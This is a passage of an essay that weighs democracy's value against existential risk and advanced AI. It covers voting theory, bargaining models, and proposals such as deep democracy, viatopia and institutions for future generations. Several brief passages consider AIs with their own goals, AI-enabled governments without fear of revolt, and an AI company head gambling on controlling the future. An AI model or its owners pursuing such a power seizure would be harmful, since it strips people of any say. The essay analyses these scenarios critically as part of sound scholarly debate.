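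Their suggested remedies include denying the vote to AIs that simply do what a particular person wants, capping AIs' total share of the vote, and limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. They think many of these rules would have to go into a constitution, where ordinary majorities could not change them. These suggestions are reasonable, but they make the survival of the mechanism depend heavily on somebody redesigning the franchise in time. The result also might not satisfy an egalitarian, because if AIs turned out to deserve an equal say, capping their votes would make the system less democratic.

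### Why elites extend the vote

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that democracy can prevent revolutions by making promises credible. In their model, a rich elite controls taxes, and a poor majority can revolt only in some years. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth, so both sides could do better by agreeing on higher taxes for the rich. But once the threat of revolt has passed, the rich have no reason to keep paying.

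Suppose, for example, that national income is 100 a year, of which the poor receive 30 and the rich 70. A successful revolution would destroy 40 and leave the poor with the other 60 a year. In a year when the poor are able to revolt, the rich offer them an extra 35, which would bring them to 65. But the poor are able to revolt in only one year in ten, and they expect to receive 30 in the other nine. The offer is therefore worth about 33 a year on average, which is less than the 60 they would get from a revolution, so they revolt.

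The rich can avoid a revolt by extending the vote. The median voter, who is poor, then sets the tax rate. If the tax transfers 35 from the rich to the poor every year, the poor have 65 and no reason to revolt, and the rich keep 35 instead of losing everything. The rich could easily break a promise to tax themselves, but taking back the vote is much harder because it requires either broad consent or a coup.

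On this account, elites who fear the alternative can accept democracy even if they don't believe in equality or trust the public's judgment. The mechanism is robust in that it doesn't require these beliefs, but an elite that stopped being afraid would have no reason to make the bargain and might be tempted to reverse it.

Advanced AI could have that effect, as Goldstein and Salib recognise, because a government with automated surveillance and soldiers might have nothing to fear from a revolt. They reply that new technology may also, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested, make extremely destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain, in which case leaders might have more to fear from their citizens than they do now. They add that the AIs may have goals of their own. Leaders might then have to bargain with them, and if the AIs were poor they might want redistribution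 too.

Neither reply is very reassuring. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a whole class of people can threaten a revolt and then call it off in return for a better deal. A lone citizen with a homemade plague can't bargain on anyone's behalf, and a world in which many people could build one would be in constant danger of extinction. A ruler who had to appease a powerful group of AIs would have a reason to share wealth or votes with them, but not obviously a reason to share anything with human beings.

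Goldstein and Salib respond in more detail to a related fear, described by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If governments live on taxes from AI companies and no longer need citizens' labour, they may stop caring what citizens want, as some oil states have. Goldstein and Salib reply that an oil state typically owns the oil and needs only a few people to extract it. If citizens owned the AIs, a government would still depend on them for taxes. They add that even if one private company owned all the AI labour, voters could easily tax the company heavily or expropriate it.

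The first of these points seems right, and it makes the ownership of AI very important. The claim about expropriation is harder to accept because it assumes that the company would obey a law taking away its property. By then, the company might control much of what the government needs to enforce that law.

### Removing bad governments without bloodshed

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed replacing the question of who should rule with the question of how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage and citizens can remove them without bloodshed. He assumed that every system will sometimes put fools or villains in charge. On this view, democracy's main advantage is that it gives citizens a routine way to remove them.

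Nobody can reliably predict which leaders and policies will work, but the people living under a policy can often tell when something has gone wrong, and elections let them replace the government with little disruption. Over many elections, a democracy should abandon more of its failed leaders and policies than a country whose rulers can ignore complaints. In Goldstein and Salib's version of the argument, voters only need to recognize failures after they happen, which is a much weaker requirement than that of Condorcet's jury theorem.

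The argument also depends on losers leaving office peacefully. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski (1999) argues that they do so because an election shows each side roughly how many people it would face in a civil war. A party that has just lost by ten points can see that it would probably lose the war too, so it prefers to wait for the next election.

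*What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) defends elections over non-electoral systems on the grounds that they make it easy to remove widely disliked leaders. It argues that appeals to equality give no clear reason to prefer elections and conflict with the independence that elected officials have from voters. The argument about removing leaders is relevant to lottocracy, since citizens can't use a lottery to dismiss the particular people who let them down.

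One weakness of this view is that it depends on voters being able to tell bad government from bad luck. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that they often can't. They claim, for example, that New Jersey beach towns turned against President Woodrow Wilson in 1916 after a series of shark attacks, though Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later disputed the evidence. If Achen and Bartels are right in general, elections still prevent civil wars and stop anyone from staying in power for decades, but they correct fewer mistakes than Popper hoped.

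Goldstein and Salib think this argument gets stronger in the far future. The range of possible futures will be wider, so governments will make more unforeseeable mistakes. Bad rulers may also live much longer, which would make a peaceful way to remove them extremely valuable.

This is a good point about mistakes that people survive, but Goldstein and Salib don't discuss errors that kill the electorate, which no later vote can correct. A greater need for elections also doesn't make them more likely to last. Goldstein and Salib argue that regular elections and the separation of powers are the best protection against any institution becoming dominant enough to abolish them. That has often been true, but this protection lasts only while elections and the separation of powers still work.

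### Living with disagreement about values

The other four mechanisms mostly concern how to get things done, but people also disagree about what is worth doing. Goldstein and Salib argue that democracy helps groups with different values compromise, because voting gives each group some influence, parliaments let them negotiate, and rights protect the losers. They also argue that democracy may improve people's values over time, because citizens who want to pass a law have to defend it to others who disagree. Mill, Dewey and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas all hoped for some version of this.

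Both benefits could become more important. The far future may contain AIs, digital copies of human minds and people with enhanced abilities, who would probably disagree about more things than humans do now. Better weapons would also make it more dangerous to fail to compromise. Goldstein and Salib say little about how to find terms that such different minds would accept, or why the strongest group would want to, which is a problem for any bargain between value systems.

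On moral progress, they consider MacAskill's worry that people who like their present values will avoid arguments that might change them. They answer that someone who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die without passing them on, while someone who preaches to others has to listen to their replies. They suggest that open exchange should therefore favour the truth over the long run, provided that it rewards true beliefs and not merely catchy ones. The argument depends mostly on that condition. Religions and advertising slogans show that ideas can spread widely without being true, and AI systems that are good at persuasion could make the problem worse.

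They then say that liberalism doesn't depend much on moral progress, because markets make people better off even when people are selfish. But they measure welfare by whether people get what they want. As they acknowledge, someone who thinks that welfare consists of pleasure, friendship or other objective goods has more reason to worry about a society stuck with bad values. There is even more reason to worry about beings whose wants don't affect the market. A rich, well-run democracy in which most voters saw nothing wrong with mistreating digital minds could pass their test for a long time if nobody checked what the digital minds wanted.

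### If a better system existed

All five mechanisms are reasons to expect good results from democracy. If someone showed that another system would do better, an instrumentalist would have to prefer it. Goldstein and Salib accept this, saying they are simply interested in which institutions are likely to produce the most value. In their example, a small group of well-meaning people could seize power, end democracy and guide society towards a future worth 50% of the best possible one, but with only a 20% chance of success. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce a future worth 45%. If a failed seizure is worth nothing, seizing power has an expected value of 10%, far below the 45% from keeping markets and democracy.

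The same arithmetic could favour seizing power. If the group's chance of success rose above 90%, its plan would have the higher expected value. Someone who thinks people have a right to an equal say would object that nobody was entitled to carry out the plan, whatever its odds. A pure instrumentalist could object only by disputing the numbers.

Some instrumentalists accept the implication. Arneson imagines three experienced climbers and two novices in danger high on a mountain, who must descend roped together. The novices demand an equal say in choosing the route because their lives also depend on it, and the climbers refuse. Arneson sides with the climbers. He thinks they would still be right if a wrong turn would lead only to broken bones or a freezing night, and even if the descent lasted for the rest of their lives. People who find the example persuasive may already put results first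 when the stakes are clear. But everyone on the mountain wants the same thing and can see who knows how to climb, while in politics people disagree about both the goal and who is qualified.

Arneson agrees that credentials are a serious problem. A government could test voters on economics or foreign affairs, but people can use that knowledge for bad ends as easily as good ones. The test would have to identify people with sound moral judgment, and Arneson says nobody has any idea how to construct one. The alternative is to give power to a party with a particular view of justice. He calls this the Bolshevik strategy and says it has a horrible record. He doesn't think these problems rule out every alternative to democracy, but they make it hard to know when we have found a better system.

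A system that produces better laws is not necessarily better overall. Arneson points out that rule by experts might produce wiser legislation and still leave people worse off, if losing the vote made them less public-spirited or less willing to cooperate. An instrumentalist also has to consider the harm done in changing systems, which may involve a coup. So she can consistently believe that experts would run the laboratories more wisely and still want to keep the laboratories under democratic control.

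Arneson remains a democrat on these grounds, but he suspects that climate change may call for authoritarian solutions, because voters may refuse to make sacrifices for foreigners and future generations. He adds that a flaw in democracy doesn't show that any alternative would be better, and that no one can say when to follow a strongman who promises to act until events resolve much of the uncertainty. This advice is sensible for most problems but less useful for a danger that might kill everyone before the uncertainty is resolved.

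The minister's colleague would flatly prohibit officials from overriding votes, because he thinks they would do so far too often. Whether he is right depends partly on how many supposed emergencies are real. Suppose that officials consider overriding a vote in 1,000 supposed emergencies over several centuries, of which only 50 are genuine. Even if they correctly identify nine in ten of the genuine emergencies and four in five of the false ones, they will override the vote in 45 genuine emergencies and 190 false ones, so about four in five overrides will be mistakes. A prohibition would have better results unless the average justified override did more than four times as much good as the average mistaken one did harm.

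The philosopher J. J. C. Smart dismissed this sort of reasoning as "rule worship". He thought it irrational for a minister to keep a rule just because it is usually useful when she knows that breaking it would do more good. Defenders of the rule can answer that she doesn't know this. The officials in the 190 false emergencies also believed they had found an exception, and many were probably just as confident. Her confidence is therefore weak evidence that she is right, and a rule that ministers could break whenever they felt sure would hardly restrain anyone.

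This case for the rule seems convincing for ordinary policies. But where extinction is possible, a justified override might easily do more than four times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, unless misused power could end in permanent tyranny. The case also depends on officials staying as fallible as they are now. If better forecasting let them recognize 99 of every 100 false emergencies, they would override only about ten votes by mistake for every 45 they overrode correctly. An instrumentalist who defended the rule because officials judge poorly would then have to consider relaxing it.

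## The view that democracy is a compromise between people who disagree

The voters who disagree about the laboratories would still disagree even if they all accepted the same forecast. Each side would do best, by its own standards, if it ran the country alone. People who see democracy as a compromise think the two sides should share power anyway, because neither can get sole control without a contest it might lose.

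### A bargain between two groups

Suppose a country has mountains and a coast. One group mostly wants wilderness and cares more about the mountains, while another mostly wants industry and cares more about the coast. Controlling the whole country would be worth 100 points to either group. The first group would get 70 of those points from the mountains and 30 from the coast, and the reverse would be true for the second.

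If they fight for control, each has a 50% chance of getting 100 points and otherwise gets nothing, which is 50 points on average. If they settle, with the first group governing the mountains and the second the coast, each gets 70 points for certain. The shares add up to more than 100 because each group gives up the region it values less. If both groups cared mostly about the coast, their shares would total exactly 100 points however they divided the regions, and an equal split would be worth no more than fighting.

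Fighting usually destroys things too. If it would ruin 40% of what each group wants, the average payoff from fighting falls to 30 points. Even a group certain to win would get only 60, so it would still prefer the 70 from the settlement. A group with a probability *p* of winning a fight that destroys a fraction *d* of the value can expect 100*p*(1 − *d*) points, which is below 70 however strong the group is once *d* is above 0.3. A 40% chance that the fight kills everybody gives the same averages as a certain loss of 40%.

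Now suppose the wilderness group counts any outcome below 90 points as worthless. The settlement is then worthless to it, so it would rather fight even with a one-in-ten chance of winning. If fighting were certain to ruin 40% of the country, the group would have no reason to start, since even victory would leave it with only 60 points. But a 40% chance of extinction would not deter it, because it would still have a 30% chance of getting the whole country, and it regards extinction as no worse than the settlement. All-or-nothing values are therefore especially dangerous when a contest might kill everyone.

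Many people have the opposite kind of values. Someone who mainly wants a comfortable life might get 95 points from a tenth of the country's wealth, and would accept that tenth unless they were almost sure of winning everything.

Both groups also need a realistic idea of their chances of winning a fight. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning one that does no damage, each expects 80 points and rejects the settlement, although they can't both be right. Elections may help if, as Przeworski thinks, each side learns from them how strong the other is.

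### Deep democracy

Majority voting is a crude way to reach a settlement, because the wilderness group could decide what happened on the coast as well as in the mountains if it had 51% of the votes. John proposes an alternative, called deep democracy, for deciding what artificial general intelligence should aim at. Developers would build the AI to follow a process "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", meaning how much that person values each possible outcome. The results would depend on both how many people cared about something and how much they cared.

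Suppose 51 villagers would each gain one point from a new road and 49 would each lose ten. A majority vote approves the road, although the total losses are nearly ten times the total gains. John mentions quadratic voting, among other mechanisms, as an attempt to do better. Each person has a budget of credits to spread over many questions. Casting *n* votes on a question uses *n*² credits, so a person can express strong support, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last.

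With 100 credits and ten questions, a voter who spends evenly casts about 3.2 votes on each question, while a voter who spends everything on one casts ten. If 30% of the voters in the referendum had spent everything on closing the laboratories, and the other 70% had opposed the closures but spread their credits evenly, the closures would have won by about 300 votes to 221 for every hundred voters. The woman who lost the referendum might then have got her way without any official overriding anybody, though she would have had no say on the other nine questions. But the mechanism measures only how strongly people feel, so a minority terrified by a false alarm could win just as easily.

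John recommends deep democracy to people who might otherwise want the system to serve their own values. Besides the danger of a race, he gives them two reasons not to try this. They may lack the power, and imposing their values on everyone would be coercive and wrong. He adds that deep democracy hedges against moral error, because no single mistaken theory can determine everything. If the best things are astronomically better than the rest, devoting even a small share of the future to them could be worth a great deal.

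Deep democracy need not be democracy in the minimal sense. An AI system that understood everyone's values well enough could satisfy John's definition without holding an election, and citizens who disliked the results might have no way to remove it. Kolodny would presumably say that the system was the citizens' superior, even if it weighed their wishes equally.

The idea is also badly underspecified, because it is much easier to favour a process that responds to everybody's values than to say which process that is. One candidate is the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. It starts from what each side would get without a deal and chooses the deal that makes the product of the sides' gains largest. If the two groups would otherwise have an even fight, each starts from 50 points, and the solution is the settlement that gives them 70 each.

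But suppose the wilderness group has an 80% chance of winning. It now starts from 80 points and the other group from 20. Nash's solution gives it the mountains and about half the coast, which is worth roughly 86 points to it and leaves the other group with 33. Both still do better than they would by fighting, but the deal largely reflects who was stronger. A designer could start from equal shares instead, but that would settle what counts as fair before the bargaining begins. The designer would also have to decide whether to include animals, future people or digital minds in the bargain.

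Trade might achieve much of this compromise without any central process. A person who loves a forest can buy it from an owner who barely cares about it, and countries mostly trade and negotiate with one another even though no world government makes them. But trade gives weight to wealth as well as to strength of feeling, so a billionaire with a passing interest can outbid a village that cares deeply. Redistribution would reduce this problem, but people would first have to agree on how much to redistribute, and they disagree about that too.

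John's case is least persuasive to someone who is very powerful and very confident in their own values. Suppose the head of a leading AI company has a 10% chance of gaining control of the future, and wants as much of the universe as possible devoted to one unusual purpose. To that person, the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed tenth of everything. An equal say among eight billion people would be worth far less, unless a great many of them shared the purpose. A race could do damage, and rivals would be likely to punish a failed attempt, but the expected harm would have to be enormous to make an equal say the better option. Moral hedging wouldn't persuade the company head either, because it appeals only to people who think they may be wrong.

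### Trade between moral views

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how humanity could reach a nearly ideal future if only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. One way would be for most people to discover the correct moral view and act on it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely. People now agree that health and wealth are important partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. But with much better technology, someone who valued pleasure and someone who valued satisfied desires might want to create completely different kinds of life. People may find moral truths, if there are any, too strange to act on, and if there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to come to agree.

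They are more hopeful about trade between people whose moral views differ. Most people might be content with a pleasant, familiar utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority who wanted as much well-being as possible took all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Sometimes the same resources could satisfy both sides. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create a society whose members were both very blissful and very wise.

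People whose values are nearly the same may find it harder to strike a bargain. Two believers who want the universe to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse think gains from trade are especially unlikely between groups that always want more resources, value each addition equally and don't mind waiting. Goldstein and Salib reply that this treats the amount to be divided as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in computing, and by exchanging their research both could reach parts of the universe that would otherwise move out of range. This gives rivals a good reason to cooperate, but it doesn't settle how they should divide the gains, and a group that could take all of them might still be tempted to do so.

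Bargaining also rewards threats. In the Forethought essay, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats and could lose most of their resources to people who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that, on many moral views, carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value. They also worry that a majority might ban something it merely has no use for, even if a minority values it above everything else.

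They think this doesn't give most people a reason to seek power, because someone with a billionth of the world's power could increase it a hundredfold and still have almost none. Such a person can probably achieve more by helping humanity to survive and reflect, in case moral views do converge. But they make an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, and these are the people it is most important for a bargain to restrain.

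In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse adds that a future worth only a tiny fraction of the best possible one could still be far better than the present. That should make people hesitate before treating every compromise as a failure. It won't persuade someone who only wants to maximise expected value, because a good compromise can be worth less than a gamble on something much better.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

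People who disagree about humanity's long-run future might still agree to keep their options open. Ord and MacAskill have suggested a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what kind of future to create before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill once thought this could be worth spending many centuries on.

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, proposes a more general idea called viatopia, an intermediate society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.) He compares viatopia to a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life. His provisional list of features includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability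 to benefit from trade, and ways of making decisions that help people achieve what they value. People with very different aims could want all of these.

Equal political power is not on the list, but in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill treats the distribution of power as one of the main questions about viatopia. He compares the task with that of the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for deliberation rather than a particular outcome. Most of the people who had to live under that process could not vote, so the comparison is not entirely reassuring.

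Goldstein and Salib call both proposals "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that they sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. They return to their example in which a seizure of power has a 20% chance of achieving 50% of the best possible value, while markets and democracy are certain to achieve 45%. MacAskill formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, so only the seizure has any chance of reaching that threshold. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which option he would recommend, or whether his answer would change if liberal institutions could guarantee only 15%.

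The example shows that a threshold makes a poor target, because anyone who cared only about crossing it would reason like the all-or-nothing wilderness group. But MacAskill uses the threshold to define which societies count as viatopias, and his definition doesn't imply that a future below it, such as one worth 45%, has no value. Someone who wanted the highest expected value would choose the liberal institutions whether they were worth 45% or 15%, since the seizure averages only 10%. MacAskill also notes that an outcome includes a society's whole history, so people who care about process can deny that a benevolent dictator could produce a nearly ideal outcome. They can therefore reject the seizure, but this argument doesn't require anyone else to reject it.

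Goldstein and Salib's objection to the long reflection is more practical. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes more than 350 times larger in two centuries, so they argue that a society could not spend that long preparing for radical change without first blocking even modest growth. They wonder whether it would have to ban AI development or the settlement of space. If the long reflection is only the kind of debate that free societies already have, they don't see what the proposal adds. And if an AI system completed the reflection in an hour, people would either have to obey its conclusions or it would have to persuade voters like everyone else, and it might well fail.

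MacAskill already partly addresses this, since he thinks superintelligence could make the reflection quite short. A society could also postpone a few irreversible steps, such as claiming other galaxies, and let the rest of its economy grow. If citizens voted for the delay, it would restrict markets but would still be democratic. The delay would be hard to keep in place, because each new electorate could repeal it, and a delay that nobody could repeal would itself be a form of lock-in.

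Neither MacAskill nor Ord seems to have published a reply to the paper, although Moorhouse has discussed it with Goldstein and Salib for Forethought, where Goldstein is a visiting scholar. In an earlier comment on MacAskill's essay, Ord disputed a related suggestion from another reader, that markets without market failures would maximise social welfare. He answered that a market can be efficient, in the sense that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, even if one person does wonderfully and eight billion are miserable. Often, most of the gain in social welfare comes from redistribution. Goldstein and Salib can accept this because their own proposal includes redistribution, but their liberalism then depends heavily on voters being able to make the rich pay.

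### When one side no longer needs the other

If people share power only out of prudence, democracy has instrumental value for them, but they don't need a common standard for judging its results. Arneson would compare political systems by impartial moral principles. The wilderness group and the industry group, by contrast, each judge the settlement by their own aims, and both can support the same constitution while hoping it leads to opposite futures. For them, the main drawback of overriding a referendum is that the losing side may stop trusting the bargain and override referendums itself when it controls the government.

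People who consider the bargain fair can also value it for its own sake. John gives both practical and principled reasons for deep democracy, but the practical ones no longer apply to somebody who gains overwhelming power. That person can impose their values and, having beaten every rival, has no race left to avoid. Only the principled objection that imposing one's values on everyone is wrong still applies. When the winner could most easily ignore that objection, the arrangement would have to rely on their conscience.

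For example, suppose new weapons raise the wilderness group's chance of winning a fight from 50% to 95%, and a fight would do no damage. The group can now expect 95 points from fighting, but only 70 from keeping its word. It may not have to fight, because the industry group can see that it would expect only five points from a fight and will accept much worse terms. Nash's solution would now give the wilderness group about 96 points and the industry group eight. The rich in Acemoglu and Robinson's model face a similar temptation once the threat of revolt has passed, and AI could shift the balance of power much more suddenly.

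A dominant group might still be generous if it had to give up very little. Some moral views could be almost fully satisfied with a small fraction of the universe's resources, and Forethought's essay recommends making sure that they get it. But the weaker groups would then depend on a gift that the dominant group could withdraw.

A binding agreement would give the groups more security, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could make unbreakable contracts. The groups would have to sign one while their chances were still roughly even, since a group that expects 95 points has no reason to bind itself to 70. They would also have to be confident that the terms were right, because their descendants could never correct them.

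## The argument that democracy may fail when survival is at stake

Groups that share power because they disagree still have a common interest in survival, since each must be alive to enjoy its part of the settlement. If elections made extinction more likely than another system would, the wilderness group and the industry group might both prefer that system. Porter and Gibbons think this possibility counts against treating democracy as a requirement of justice. They argue from the premises of Rawls, who thought justice did require democracy.

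### An argument from Rawls's premises

In Rawls's thought experiment, the people choosing principles for their society don't know which generation they belong to. They therefore have to choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. From there, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An existential catastrophe would kill people or permanently destroy their ability to develop a sense of justice and pursue a good life.
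2. People who didn't know their generation would therefore be greatly concerned to reduce existential risk.
3. Voter ignorance, voter irrationality and short-termism make democracies worse at dealing with remote, unlikely or complicated dangers, and most existential risks are of this kind.
4. Some non-democratic systems that protect other liberties may have these faults to a lesser degree.
5. It is therefore doubtful whether democracy always minimises existential risk.
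6. So the people choosing have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice.

The argument doesn't depend on the enormous number of future people. Porter and Gibbons say that a generation facing a risk close to Ord's estimate of one in six would want to reduce it to protect itself. They also point out that Rawls put basic needs ahead of even the basic liberties, because people can't make much use of their rights without food or safety.

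The argument depends most on its third premise. Voters have little reason to study politics, since one vote almost never decides anything. Somebody who spent a month reading about pathogens before the referendum on the laboratories would very probably not have changed the result, so her neighbours were sensible not to bother, from a selfish point of view. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. The economist Bryan Caplan explains irrationality in a similar way. A voter who enjoys believing that scientists exaggerate, or whose friends all believe it, suffers almost no harm from being wrong at the ballot box, but he might lose those friends if he changed his mind.

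Short-termism is partly psychological, so it affects every political system. Porter and Gibbons think elections make it worse, because politicians can take credit for benefits that arrive before the next election and leave the costs to people who can't yet vote. The incentive to leave the laboratories open is very strong. If the one-in-a-thousand risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe during a four-year term is about one in 2,500. A prime minister who leaves them open will almost certainly finish her term without a disaster, and if one does happen, no voters will survive to punish her. If she closes them, nobody will see the disaster she prevented, and she will lose votes over the taxes and the missing treatments.

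A dictator has much the same incentive, because he probably won't see a disaster in his time either, and his generals may dislike the taxes as much as voters do. The third premise therefore shows only that democracies are likely to neglect existential risk. The case against requiring democracy depends on the fourth premise, that some other system may neglect it less.

### The injured horse and political experimentalism

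Porter and Gibbons support the fourth premise with an analogy. Forrest has a few minutes to bet on several different kinds of horse race. He knows that different breeds suit different races, so he doubts that one horse will win them all. Then a colt limps past with three legs in casts. Unless Forrest has some reason to think the other horses are in even worse shape, he should doubt that the colt will win any race, let alone all of them. The colt represents democracy, whose faults are well known, and the horses Forrest hasn't seen represent the many political systems that nobody has tried.

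They argue for what they call political experimentalism, which lets societies try different political systems and compare them instead of ruling out every non-democratic one in advance. Rawls took a similar attitude to economics. He thought we couldn't use a theory of justice to choose between private ownership and socialism for every country, because the answer depended largely on a country's history and circumstances.

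Porter and Gibbons would remove equal political liberty from Rawls's principles but keep all the other basic liberties, along with fair equality of opportunity and the requirement that social inequalities benefit everyone. A law that gave some citizens fewer votes would have to make those citizens better off, for example by protecting their lives. These conditions rule out ordinary autocracy. Porter and Gibbons don't claim that any particular system would do better than democracy, or that their reason is decisive.

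Even so, this kind of reason is easy to find. Probably no institution always minimises existential risk. A free press might publish instructions for making a plague, so by the same reasoning the people choosing have some reason not to require a free press. Porter and Gibbons accept that their argument could lead to further revisions of this sort, but it isn't clear why the revisions should stop before removing most of the liberties that were supposed to make the experiments safe.

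Forrest also has an easier task than a society would, because he will know by evening which horses won, while a society probably couldn't tell whether it had halved its existential risk or doubled it. Porter and Gibbons recognise this problem and suggest judging political systems by how well they promote informed, rational and long-term decisions in general. This is a sensible substitute, since a country that prepares well for epidemics is probably better placed to survive an engineered one.

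But experiments with existential risk also endanger people who aren't taking part. Suppose ten countries that contributed equally to the world's risk gave up democracy. One then reduced its contribution by a quarter, and the other nine each increased theirs by a twentieth. The world would be in more danger than before, at least until the nine worked out which country to copy.

### Whether crowds can make up for ignorance

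Landemore and others who defend the wisdom of crowds would reject the third premise. Porter and Gibbons reply that on many important questions voters probably lack the minimum competence that both Condorcet's theorem and the argument from diversity require. They also argue, more originally, that the right answer is often not on the ballot. In most elections, no party offers a policy on existential risk, so voters cannot choose a good one.

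Another defence is that voters can use shortcuts. Someone who knows nothing about pathogens can follow a party, a newspaper or an expert she trusts. Porter and Gibbons answer that she would first have to find out which sources deserve her trust, which takes effort she has little reason to make. Many people choose sources because they find them entertaining or already agree with them. This seems right, but a minister who isn't a biologist also has to decide which biologists to believe. He may choose better because he has more time and his decision matters more, but he still has to rely on shortcuts.

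Defenders of democracy can also point to its record on prosperity and famine. Porter and Gibbons reply that scholars disagree about whether elections or broader liberal institutions produced that record. They cite the political scientist Stefan Wurster, who argues that democracies get better results on climate change, at best, only for local and technically easy problems. They add that most of today's non-democracies are authoritarian, so comparing democracies with them provides little evidence about how a liberal system without equal votes would perform.

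That last reply is fair, but it rules out almost all the available evidence about their alternative. Some fairly liberal societies have lacked equal suffrage. Britain in the 1840s had a parliament, independent courts and a lively press, but only a small minority of adults could vote, and about a million people died in the Irish famine under its rule. This is only one old case, and the right to vote depended on property rather than knowledge, but it suggests that people without votes may find it hard to make even a liberal government protect their lives.

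### Four possible conclusions

Someone who thinks elected governments do too little about existential risk could draw conclusions of very different strength. Each needs further premises.

| Conclusion | Example | What would also have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Reform democracy | An advisory assembly for future generations | Elected governments would do better with better information or incentives |
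| Delegate some decisions | A safety board that parliament can abolish | Specialists would answer a limited question better, and politicians would leave them alone |
| Suspend democracy for a time | Emergency rule | Normal procedures can't deal with the danger, and the rulers would use their power well and give it back |
| Replace democracy | Epistocracy or lottocracy | Another system would do better for generations, even after the costs of the change |

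The case for suspending or replacing democracy also needs a moral premise. Anyone who thinks an equal say is valuable in itself must accept that the expected gain outweighs the wrong of taking that say away (*G* > *V*). The case for reform doesn't need this premise as long as everyone keeps an equal vote.

### Reforming democracy

John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, trace short-termism to politicians' knowledge, motives and institutional incentives. One of the three proposals they think governments could adopt now is to set up research institutes inside government to study long-term trends. The United States had something similar in its Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. Congress abolished the office even though, according to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels had helped to save about $60 billion.

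Another proposal is a futures assembly of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot and paid a high salary, who would advise the government on behalf of future generations for about two years. The deliberations of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, though that assembly had no mandate to represent future generations. John and MacAskill would also require legislators to set out the long-term effects of their bills in posterity impact statements. In a strict version, legislators would pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage.

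Their fourth proposal, which they call speculative, is an upper house of parliament devoted entirely to future generations. Its members would probably be citizens chosen by lot, perhaps with some experts, and a bill would have to pass both houses to become law. The members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out some decades later. In one version, the people serving in the upper house at that later time would set the pensions, knowing that their own successors would judge them.

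The upper house and the impact statements would not have helped much with the laboratories. The laboratories are already open, so the danger comes from parliament doing nothing. The upper house can block bills, but it can't close a laboratory unless the other house agrees, and an impact statement is required only when someone proposes a bill. The research institute and the futures assembly look more useful, because they could draw public attention to a neglected danger. Voters who distrusted the government's advisers might listen to an assembly of a hundred people like themselves.

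A worse problem with the pension scheme is that results would rarely show whether members had taken a catastrophic risk. If they ignored the advisers and let the laboratories stay open for ten years, then in 999 cases out of 1,000 nothing would happen and the members would seem to have been right. In the remaining case everyone would be dead, so no one could cut the members' pensions. The scheme might work for public debt or soil erosion, but for rare catastrophes the reviewers would have to judge the risks members took instead of the results.

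Porter and Gibbons object that most such reforms make governments care more about the future without making them understand it, which could lead to what they call "ignorant and irrational long-termism". They are more hopeful about assemblies chosen by lot, whose members can question experts and have time to think. But they note that these assemblies would have mainly advisory powers, and that an assembly that excluded the most ignorant citizens might do better. They also point out that two other popular reforms, quotas for young legislators and extra weight for young people's votes, already violate equal political liberty.

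Probably no reform could satisfy them, since they ask whether the reformed democracy would *always* minimise existential risk. Their own account of justice between generations suggests a lower standard. They say each generation would want earlier ones to have done what they reasonably could. A reformed democracy might meet that standard even if some untried system would be slightly safer.

### Delegating to independent bodies

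A legislature can also delegate a limited question to people who don't have to win elections. *Institutions for Future Generations* lists proposals that include independent agencies outside the cabinet that may still have cabinet-level authority. If parliament had already set up a board with the power to close dangerous laboratories when the new technique was discovered, the officials would not have needed to stretch a statute on floods and epidemics. Voters could still have elected a parliament that abolished the board, so they would have kept an equal say in the minimal sense.

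Delegation is easiest to justify when politicians can state what they want and leave the measuring to specialists. Parliament might decide that no laboratory may add more than one chance in a million a year of a global catastrophe. A board of biologists would then work out which laboratories exceeded that limit. Biologists have no special knowledge of where the limit should be, because that depends on how many treatments patients should give up for a given reduction in risk, which is not a biological question.

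The main difficulty is that a board the voters can abolish may not survive its first unpopular decision. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill conclude that bodies with vetoes or similar powers are too partisan, for now, to outlast a change of government. Politicians could make the board harder to abolish, but that would also make it harder to correct. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, imagines an extreme version of such a board, a supreme court of climate experts that could strike down laws that worsen the climate crisis.

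### Suspending democracy in an emergency

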